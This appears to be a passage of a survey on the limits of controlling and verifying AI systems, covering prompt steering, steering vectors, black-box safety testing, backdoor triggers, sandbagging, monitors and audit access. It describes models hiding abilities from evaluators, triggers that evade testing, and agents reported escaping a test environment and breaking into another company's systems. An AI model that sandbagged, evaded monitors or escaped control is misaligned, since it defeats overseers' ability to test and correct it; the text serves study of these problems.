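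The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine violates whether it obeys or not. This shows that no agent can carry out every possible order. But a person couldn't carry out that order either, so we learn little from it about how reliably a machine would follow orders that make sense.

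The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about a procedure that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to check, and they need not build an AI that runs arbitrary programs.

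A finite proof can cover endless runs by using an invariant, a property that every step preserves. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0, adds or subtracts 2 each time the user presses a key, and opens a safe if the counter ever reaches 7. The counter starts even, every step keeps it even, and 7 is odd, so the safe stays shut whatever the user does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that looks just as simple. It searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody knows whether this program would ever open the safe, because the answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted.

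A neural network that processes one input of limited length performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so strictly, Rice's theorem does not apply to it, and a tester could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 tokens. Pérez-Acle proved that time limits in general make safety decidable without making it quick to decide. For any checker that is always right, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker can avoid a mistake only by taking about as long as the program is allowed to run.

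In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that such obstacles were rare and came mainly from programs designed to cause them. Neither trained networks nor the programs they write are random, so this is weak evidence about AI. A system trying to get its code past a checker would be closer to the worst case.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes the limits of a fixed verifier to the amount of information in individual cases, regardless of computing time. But complexity alone need not prevent a proof. For example, a program that stops immediately but has a million random, unused bits after its last instruction is very complex but easy to prove harmless.

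The remaining disagreement is about engineering. Alfonseca and colleagues hold that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that machines for problems such as epidemics and climate change could not work under those restrictions. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary model, but propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Nobody yet knows whether a highly capable system can be built that way. For an existing network, CSER's reply shows only that undecidability does not rule out a proof, and nobody designed the weights to make one easy to find.

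A proof of safety would also depend on conditions that it could not establish, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the formal definition of safety must match what people mean by safety, and the system in the proof must match the one in use. A sandbox, which blocks forbidden actions while a program runs, avoids the need to prove that program safe, but someone must then show that every way out passes through the sandbox's controls.

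## Since 2023: how far a language model can be steered

A network that nobody can explain might still be steerable, much as Ashby's child can open a door without seeing the latch. Since 2023, researchers have used control theory to work out which outputs a user can get from a language model and how reliably.

### A text as a state

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies the terms of control theory to language models. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the weights are fixed, the sequence so far determines these probabilities, so the sequence is the state. At each step the input is either a token that the user adds or nothing, in which case the model adds a token. The output is the last few tokens of the sequence. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prompt leads to exactly one output.

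Kalman's tests do not apply to a language model when its state is the text so far. The tests count the independent directions in which inputs can move a state described by n numbers. A text has no fixed n, because every token makes it longer, and it has no directions, because sentences cannot be scaled and added like vectors. In Kalman's equations, the input and the system's own dynamics act together at every step, whereas each new token comes from either the user or the model. The goal of reaching any state from any other also has to change, because a text of twenty tokens cannot become a text of ten.

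Researchers therefore ask about outputs instead of states. For a given starting text, a model's reachable set is the set of outputs that some allowed input can produce. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the user types the desired output. They call a model "output controllable" if every possible output is reachable from every starting text.

Any limit on the length of the prompt rules this out. The Falcon models tested have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, or 16 bits per token, so there are about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens. These prompts can produce at most one in 65,000 of the 2¹⁷⁶ possible eleven-token outputs. The data-rate theorem rests on the same kind of count. But most eleven-token sequences are gibberish, so the count is a poor guide to how many useful outputs are reachable.

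### Finding a prompt for one token

Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a prompt could steer a model to a single target token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, where the number is the model's size in billions of weights. In each trial, an automatic search looked for a short prompt that, placed before a passage of Wikipedia text, would make the target the model's most probable next token.

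| Target token | Share reached with up to 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | over 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | over 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

Some tokens that the model had ranked least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the evenly drawn targets that the search reached, the original rank made little difference to how long the prompt had to be. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can make the model produce it.

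These shares are minimums, because a failed search does not show that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues proved a theorem about self-attention to show when no prompt of a given length can produce an output. A self-attention layer in the network replaces each token's representation with a weighted average of contributions from the tokens it can draw on, some in the prompt and the rest in the starting text. If the starting text pulls the result away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that pull, and a short prompt can cancel only a limited amount.

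The theorem measures the pull by running the layer on the starting text alone and taking the part of the result at right angles to the target. If the size of that part is d for any token of the starting text, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target when

d > kγ.

The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the starting text and the maximum size of the prompt's token representations. If γ is 0.1 and d is 0.75, the theorem rules out every prompt of seven tokens or fewer, but eight may not be enough. The theorem covers only one layer, whereas a language model has dozens, with other operations between them. Because γ grows exponentially with the size of the representations, the theorem may rule out very little in practice.

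The search tailored each prompt to one passage and one token, and the trials recorded only whether the model produced that token. Control usually also means producing the output reliably and leaving other behaviour unchanged. For example, a company that wants polite replies from a chatbot needs an instruction that works whatever the customer writes and keeps the replies as accurate as before. Each of these requirements needs its own evidence, because a prompt that works once may fail with the next customer, and even one that always works may make the answers worse.

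### The same request in many conversations

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability by treating a whole conversation as a control process. The inputs are the user's messages, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as its length or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A value is reachable from a given opening if some message leads to it, and controllable if it is reachable from nearly all openings. The study also measured calibration, which is how closely the result matches the request. Calibration can be poor even when every value is controllable, as with a heater that can produce every temperature but has scrambled numbers on its dial. Users would have to work out the scrambling before they could set it properly.

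The method needs only black-box access. It divides the possible outputs into N bins, sends m random messages and records which bins the replies fall into. If a random message has probability p of producing a reply in a given bin, all m messages miss that bin with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten bins and p = 0.05, 104 messages bring this bound below 5 per cent.

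This guarantee covers only outputs that the chosen kind of message produces reasonably often. A random sample would almost never include the prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found by searching. If the method finds that a model does not produce some output, that finding applies only to messages like those in the sample, and someone who searches for unusual messages might still get the output.

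To count as controllable, a value must be reachable from every opening in a second random sample. With 57 openings in that sample, a value reachable from 90 per cent of all possible openings has about one chance in 400 of passing, and a value reachable from 95 per cent has about one chance in 19. Few unreliable values therefore pass, but a value may also fail because of only a few openings from which it can't be reached.

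In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories of a given formality. After each story, they told the model the requested formality score, the score the story had received, and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. When the first message included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some prompt could produce the requested scores, so SmolLM3-3B could reach them but did not do so reliably.

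The feedback worked less well than an engineer might expect. The models often overshot the target, whereas a thermostat that receives the size of its error can use it to settle there. Calibration was also poor. With no examples, a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the scale, so these figures may understate what the largest current models can do. Results also varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an odd or even number or for a text of a given length. The best image generator was typically off by three or four when asked for up to 20 objects, and no generator could reliably put an object where the user wanted it. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to a different task,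 set of messages or set of openings.

### Models with a fixed-size state

Some language models, called state-space models, have an internal state much closer to the one Kalman studied. Mamba, the best known of them, keeps a fixed-length list of numbers in each layer and updates it with every token, using equations of the same form as Kalman's. However, Mamba's effective matrices change from token to token, which lets a layer keep or discard information depending on its input, whereas the simple rank tests assume constant matrices. The tests also assume that the controller can apply any numbers as input, but a user has to choose tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each later layer receives the previous layer's output. A layer could therefore pass the control test even if no prompt could bring it to most of its states.

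*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes versions of Mamba whose matrices have a form that guarantees controllability or observability. These versions reportedly predict text better and train more efficiently, but these gains are not evidence that a user can steer the finished model more easily.

*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) measures a less demanding property, how strongly each token affects later outputs. Its Influence Score adds up the sizes of a token's effects on the output at its own position and on every later output. If a layer's state is a single number that halves at each step, a token that changes the output at its own position by 1 changes the next by 0.5 and the one after by 0.25, for a total of nearly 2. The score treats the layer's matrices as fixed,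 although in Mamba changing a token changes them. It also ignores signs, so opposite effects add to the score instead of cancelling.

In three Mamba models, Influence Scores were six to eleven times higher in late layers than in early ones, and the larger models had higher scores. Other findings are hard to use because the preprint contradicts itself. Its abstract reports a strong bias towards recent tokens, but its results section reports that early prompt tokens had more influence than later ones. According to the abstract, only one model gave more weight to content words than to words like "the", but according to the results section, all three did. Even a reliable Influence Score would show only that a token matters, not which states or outputs a user could reach by choosing tokens.

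### Adding a vector to the activations

Someone with white-box access can steer a model without relying on a prompt, by changing its activations while it runs. The usual method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To find the direction for baseball, a researcher runs the model on texts that involve baseball and texts that don't, then averages the activations in one layer for each group. The difference between the averages is the steering vector. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), which the researcher scales to length 1, giving (1, 0). Steering with a strength of 4 adds four times this vector, so an activation of (1, 2) becomes (5, 2), and the later layers use the changed activation.

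In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this method with others on 500 concepts and two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. A second language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

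| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Steering towards it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

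Prompting, or asking the model for the concept, worked best, and its advantage was greater on the larger model. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference between averages scored about 0.24 on both. The best score was only a little over half the maximum, so no method came close to controlling the models dependably.

The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. A direction that researchers can use to read a concept therefore won't necessarily work for pushing the model towards it. Similarly, in Kalman's theory, a system can be observable without being controllable.

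With every steering method, the model followed its instructions less well as soon as the researchers increased the steering strength. In the earlier layers, increasing it too far also made the concept itself appear less. Nosrati and colleagues list the choice of strength as an unsolved problem, because a fixed strength can be too weak for one text and too strong for another.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. These networks learn unlabelled features, so someone has to label them afterwards, and AxBench used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people had given their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With the new labels, steering came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA but still fell short of prompting.

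Part of that gain comes from choosing the features. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 feature-tag pairs from each set of posts, filtering partly by an estimate of how well each feature would steer. They showed that some concepts have features that steer well, but the concept a user wants may not be among them. They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging how good the features are but, as they acknowledge, much less for choosing a way to control the model.

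### Changing one thing only

Researchers who edit a model's weights test for side effects. Suppose an editor wants the model to name a company's new chief executive. Nosrati and colleagues describe three tests for such an edit. The model should give the new name in answer to the original question (reliability) and to rewordings of it (generalization), and its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same (locality). Locality is the hardest to establish because the unrelated questions include nearly everything anyone could ask, and an evaluator can try only a few. An edit is also permanent, whereas a prompt or a steering vector stops having an effect when the user removes it.

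One way to limit side effects is to intervene only when necessary. Adding the same vector to every activation is open-loop control, because the push does not depend on the state, although Nosrati and colleagues class steering vectors as feedback control. A method called LiSeCo uses feedback. It requires a linear probe for each layer, trained to score a property of the text such as toxicity, and a permitted range for the score. While the model is running, LiSeCo checks each activation and leaves it alone if its score is within the range. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the score back into the range. For example, if the score is just the first number of an activation and the upper limit is 2, LiSeCo changes (3, 1) to (2, 1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

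LiSeCo comes with a proof that the corrected activation will be within the range. Few other steering methods offer any guarantee, and Nosrati and colleagues conclude that control with enforceable limits "remains largely unrealized". But LiSeCo's proof covers only the probe's score, and the probe was trained on a limited set of labelled examples. If a toxic sentence produces activations that the probe scores as harmless, LiSeCo will let it through without violating the guarantee.

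## Since 2024: what outside testing of a model can certify

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access to an AI model, so they can query it and read its outputs but cannot see its weights or activations. They can learn a great deal about what the model does this way, but it is much harder to establish that it will never misbehave or that it lacks some ability. Two papers from 2026 tried to state those limits precisely.

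### What queries can reveal

In 2024, researchers used the public interface of a commercial language model to recover its hidden width, the number of values its last hidden layer outputs. The principle resembles Kalman's rank test. A language model's last step multiplies those hidden values by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If there were only two hidden values, every set of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of the matrix, so at most two sets could be independent, however large the vocabulary. An outsider who can obtain enough sets of scores can therefore find the width by counting the independent ones. This works because outsiders already know how such models are generally built. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the 2024 result in explaining why companies are reluctant to give outsiders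 access.

Outsiders can also look for faults. In November 2026, Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used a blinded test to measure how well a language model finds them when the researchers know the answers. Liu and Yang trained prediction models on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. Each model takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and predicts either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, for each outcome, which gave eight clean models.

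The researchers then made three copies of each clean model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code to send any inputs to the model under audit, but it received only predictions in return. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention that flaws had been planted.

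The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes on 24 flawed models. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversed risk factors. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, it listed the planted flaw first. A script the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, so the task did not require a language model. A general auditor would be more useful for kinds of flaw that nobody has specified in advance, which the study did not test.

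The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of its reports by program, and 60 per cent failed the check they had fixed in advance. They worked out why only after seeing the results:

| Outcome of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: a real effect, but below the size threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true only of some patients | 79 | 7% |
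| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

On the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem, and the average list had 17 items, compared with 10 for the flawed models. A report of a problem was therefore weak evidence that someone had planted one. However, anyone with the same access can check each report with further queries, as the researchers' program did.

Liu and Yang compared black-box and white-box access only on the two clean neural networks. In six further runs, they let the auditor read the weights as well, and they measured how closely the formula it wrote for each network matched the network's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formulas scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them, so the weights made almost no difference to the description. The comparison did not test whether the weights help an auditor find flaws.

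An auditor that chooses its own inputs can find even a rare flaw if it knows which inputs to vary. One planted flaw changed the predictions for only the 1 per cent of patients who were unconscious, and the auditor found it every time because it only had to switch a single input on and off. A language model accepts any text, so its testers have no comparable list of inputs to vary.

### Bad behaviour on rare inputs

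*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be about a model that misbehaves only on "triggers", inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold in a snowy region. The more worrying case is a model that can tell testing from real use, because any sign of real use could act as a trigger.

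Let ε be the frequency of triggers in testing and δ their frequency in use. Let L be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, where the loss for each input runs from 0 to 1. The tester wants to estimate the model's risk, which is its average loss in use. If he draws m test inputs at random, his expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, half of all inputs in real use are triggers, and L is 1. The chance of meeting no trigger in 1,000 tests is 0.905, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.113. The tester needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one trigger.

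The argument compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on triggers. If the safe model's loss is always zero, the two risks are 0 and 0.5. A tester who has met no trigger sees the same results from both models and so must give both the same estimate. An estimate of 0.25 is off by 0.25 for each model, and any other estimate is further off for one of them. The tester meets no trigger 90.5 per cent of the time, so even the best tester has a worst-case expected error of about 0.226 in this example. Srivastava's proof uses a cruder step, so its lower bound on the error is only half as large.

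The danger arises because triggers are more common in use than in testing. If they were as rare in use as in testing, the bound would fall from 0.113 to about 0.00002. If 3 in 1,000 real inputs were triggers, 1,000 tests drawn at random from real use would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time, so clean results would be good evidence that triggers are rarer than that. Clean results on an unrepresentative test set show only that triggers are rare in that set.

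### A tester who chooses the inputs

Random testing is a weak strategy, since an engineer who thinks of snow can go and test in snow. Srivastava therefore also considered an adaptive tester, who chooses each input in the light of earlier outputs. To defeat this tester, his proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs. Every new input then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, whatever the tester has learned so far, and the worst-case expected error is at least

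(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the numbers above, this is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. The proof needs randomly scattered triggers, which, as Srivastava points out, are on average no more common in use than in testing. Someone who ran no tests and declared the model safe would be wrong about its average loss by only about 0.0001. That still means about 100 failures in a million requests, which can matter, but it is a different problem from a model that passes its tests and then fails half the time.

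Srivastava used cryptography to obtain a large gap against an adaptive tester. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. In his construction, each input has two parts and is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever supplies the inputs in real use holds the secret and can make every input a trigger, while a tester without the secret has almost no chance of producing one.

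This result assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. A tester who could do so would be able to pick any second part, calculate the matching first part, and have a trigger. Anyone who read the function out of the model's weights could do the same. Srivastava states that the result fails without this second assumption.

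The argument may not need the cryptography. If every real request carried a long secret password that switched the bad behaviour on, a tester who had never seen the password could only guess at it. He would do just as badly, and this version needs no trapdoor function. In both versions, the tester fails because he never sees a real request, and a single one would be enough to expose the behaviour.

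This matters for Srivastava's comparison with white-box testing, where the tester has a probe that inspects the model's internals and flags triggers, and can correct for the probe's mistakes. For example, if a probe flags 90 per cent of triggers and 10 per cent of other inputs, and it flags 26 per cent of the inputs from real use, then the true share of triggers is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20 per cent. To make this correction, the tester has to know the probe's error rates, and measuring them requires examples of triggers.

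The white-box tester is also allowed to sample inputs from real use, while the black-box testers are not, so the comparison is unequal. A black-box tester with the same access could average the model's loss over real inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true value, 185 inputs are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Srivastava's theorem requires about 9,900 inputs from real use and another 9,900 from testing for the same precision, even with a perfect probe. Fewer might suffice, but the result gives no reason to attribute the improvement to the probe.

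A probe might still help when nobody can measure harm directly on real inputs. However, the theorem's figure looks too low for rare triggers. The proof treats all 9,900 test inputs as evidence about the loss on triggers, but if 1 in 10,000 inputs is a trigger, only about one of the test inputs would be.

Srivastava acknowledges that his bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces such triggers. The bounds support the narrower conclusion that good results on a test set cannot guarantee a model's safety on inputs that the test set barely covers. Testers can add more examples of a known kind of input, such as snow, but to catch a trigger that nobody has thought of, they need information from outside the test set, such as monitoring of real use.

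### What a pass establishes

Evaluation also depends on what the evaluator can tell apart. Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites work in which replacing the judge changed a benchmark score although the responses stayed the same. The paper appeared in October 2026 and, like Srivastava's, is a single-author preprint. It describes the evaluator and the model under test by how each partitions inputs, grouping together those it cannot tell apart. Its main assumption is that a model must give the same reply to inputs it cannot distinguish.

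Suppose there are four inputs, 1 to 4, and the evaluator can see only whether an input belongs to {1, 2} or to {3, 4}. In Mahran's echo test, the evaluator sends an input, and the model passes if it sends back something that the evaluator cannot tell from that input. This evaluator accepts 1 or 2 as an echo of 1, for instance. Four models might reply as follows:

| Model | Reply to 1 | Reply to 2 | Reply to 3 | Reply to 4 | Result |
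|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| Sees all four, but hides it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | passes |
| Cannot tell 1 from 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | fails on 3 |
| Sees all four, but pretends to confuse 1 with 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | fails on 3 |

A model that cannot distinguish 1 from 3 must fail if the evaluator sends both, because it gives the same reply to each and no single reply is acceptable for both. A model that passes on all four inputs must therefore distinguish at least what the evaluator distinguishes. Passing sets only a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, because a model that makes finer distinctions can give the same replies. Moore's 1956 theorem gave a similarly one-sided result for the number of states in a closed box.

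Failing a test shows the limit of a model's ability only if the model is trying to pass. The last two models in the table behave identically, although one lacks an ability and the other is hiding it. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Mahran proved that no evaluator can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone. He concludes that a developer who relies only on behaviour to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability has to assume that the model is cooperating.

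Any model that can pass the echo test can distinguish enough inputs to pass every other test that the same evaluator can grade, as long as each question has an acceptable answer. Harder questions from that evaluator therefore cannot establish more about what the model distinguishes. An evaluator that can tell more inputs apart can establish more. If it could see all four inputs, a cooperative model would have to echo each one exactly, which would show that it distinguished all four. The first two models in the table would both fail, and the evaluator still could not tell which of them was hiding something.

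The theory also implies that failing the echo test should not be treated as a sign of concealment. An evaluator who flags every model that fails will flag all the honestly weaker models and miss any model that hides its extra ability by behaving exactly like the evaluator's equal. Mahran recommends including honestly weak models when testing a concealment detector, to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

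Asking the model about its abilities does not remove the asymmetry. An echo test on both inputs will refute a false answer that it can distinguish 1 from 3, but no test of its behaviour can prove that the opposite answer is a lie. Even honest answers may omit the model's blind spots, because it responds to two inputs it cannot distinguish as if they were the same input.

The echo test is more useful in the proof than as a practical test of language models. A program that merely copies its input passes perfectly without being competent at anything, and most language models can repeat a prompt. Mahran accepts this and treats telling inputs apart as necessary for a task but not sufficient. Under the theory, when a model that can copy its prompt gives a wrong answer, the error is due to a lack of competence. The half of the theory meant for detecting weak models is therefore of little use for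 such a model, but the half about hidden ability still applies.

### Changing the model to expose it

An evaluator who can alter a model can learn more than its unaltered behaviour shows. Mahran discusses 2025 experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to language models' weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but when the researchers instructed models to underperform, it raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability.

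Other researchers have trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the user supplies a password. Fine-tuning these models on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. In some cases a different prompt was enough, which means the imitation was not exact.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because noise and fine-tuning produce a new model, and a prompt succeeds only where the imitation is imperfect. They show that sandbagging was often fragile in the cases studied so far. But in most of those cases researchers had created the sandbagging through instructions or training, so the success rates may not carry over to a model that developed it in some other way.

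### Probes and additional monitors

The argument about floors and ceilings also applies to probes. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations differ, but equal readings do not show that the activations are the same. For example, a probe that reads only the first of two numbers gives 3 for both (3, 1) and (3, 5). Failing to find a distinction therefore proves that it is absent only if the probe loses no information about the activations, and even then only in the layer the probe reads.

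Developers can also use several monitors at once. Mahran's criterion is that a new monitor adds something exactly when it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. Suppose one monitor separates {1, 2} from {3, 4} and another separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Neither monitor alone can identify an input, but together they identify all four. A second copy of the first monitor would add nothing. In Mahran's own example, one judge reads only the final answer to a problem and another reads only the reasoning, so together they can recognise a correct answer with flawed reasoning.

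Under this criterion, five verdicts from the same judge are no better than one. In practice they may help, because voting can average out a judge's random mistakes, which the theory leaves out. Voting cannot correct an error that every judge makes. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that leading language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If similar mistakes mean similar blind spots, adding another leading model to a panel of judges may help less than its general ability suggests.

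The criterion is exact, but applying it requires knowing which distinctions each monitor can make, and nobody has a complete list of these for a language model. It also gives every distinction equal weight, so a monitor that detects only a document's font would count as an improvement. Developers have to decide separately which distinctions matter, including when they add a monitor that reads an AI agent's reasoning.

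### How much depends on the assumptions

The guarantee that a weak model will fail holds only if the evaluator tries every input that the claim covers. An evaluator can do this with four inputs, but not with every prompt that a language model could receive. If the evaluator tries only some of the inputs, a pass supports a claim only about those. Mahran does not estimate how many tests it would take to find two inputs that a model confuses.

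The theory also assumes that the model has no memory, so the same input always gets the same reply. An evaluator could treat a whole conversation as a single input, but this makes exhaustive probing even less realistic. Language model output is also usually partly random. Mahran handles this by counting the random seed as part of the input, which helps only if the evaluator can hold the seed fixed.

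Without a fixed seed, a weak model can pass by luck. A model that cannot distinguish 1 from 3 might answer 1 or 3 with equal chance, and so pass on both inputs a quarter of the time. Mahran proved that no strategy passes more often. If the evaluator sends each input five times, the chance of passing every test falls to about 1 in 1,000.

The third assumption is that partitions are exact, so the model either fully distinguishes two inputs or treats them as identical. Real models often distinguish inputs weakly or unreliably, and nobody has yet extended the theory to such cases. The conclusion that behaviour gives no ceiling is the most robust, because it requires only that exact imitation be possible in principle. The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, but it does not show that a model could work them out or would tend to do so. To pass as the evaluator's equal, a model would also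 have to know what the evaluator can and cannot see.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for more access to a model than its developer wants to give, because developers worry about trade secrets and private data. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

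Goyal and colleagues also describe a 2025 auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. This is evidence that greater access helps, but it does not show whether the weights, the training data or both made the difference.

Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to compare the effects of access, data and compute. They tested several levels of each and measured how well the auditor did with every combination. Access ranged from a model's final output to its hidden layers, data was the number of queries, and compute was the size of the neural network the auditor trained for the audit.

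In the first audit, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries and a larger auditing network usually reduced the error more than access to hidden layers did. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can estimate it.

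The second audit looked for cheating. A dishonest developer might answer a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction changes but looks plausible. The auditor's score was the chance of ranking a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. When the auditor saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.5 regardless of data or compute, because those predictions did not distinguish honest responses from dishonest ones. Seeing the raw number behind the prediction raised the average score by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about the input.

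The third audit tried to detect lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a system prompt had either asked the model to answer truthfully or told it to deceive the user. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not that prompt. These were the average scores, on the same scale as before:

| Auditor's access | Examples to learn from | Score |
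|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit of access, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the auditing network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 examples. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access based on one model might be wrong for another.

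These experiments indicate which resources matter for which task, but the exact scores deserve less weight. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and the charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by its result on the test data. A real auditor doesn't have the correct answers, so couldn't choose a run this way. The auditing networks also learned from labelled examples of cheating and lying, which a real auditor may not have.

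The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training examples. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind of lie, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. When the auditor could see hidden layers, adding more examples of the original kind usually made the detectors slightly worse on the new kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for some other reason.

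## Since 2025: supervising AI agents with limited human attention

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps by writing code, sending messages or operating other software. Tests before release cannot cover everything an agent might do, so organisations also have people monitor it while it works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. Supervising agents gets harder as they run for longer and in greater numbers, because the supply of human attention grows much more slowly.

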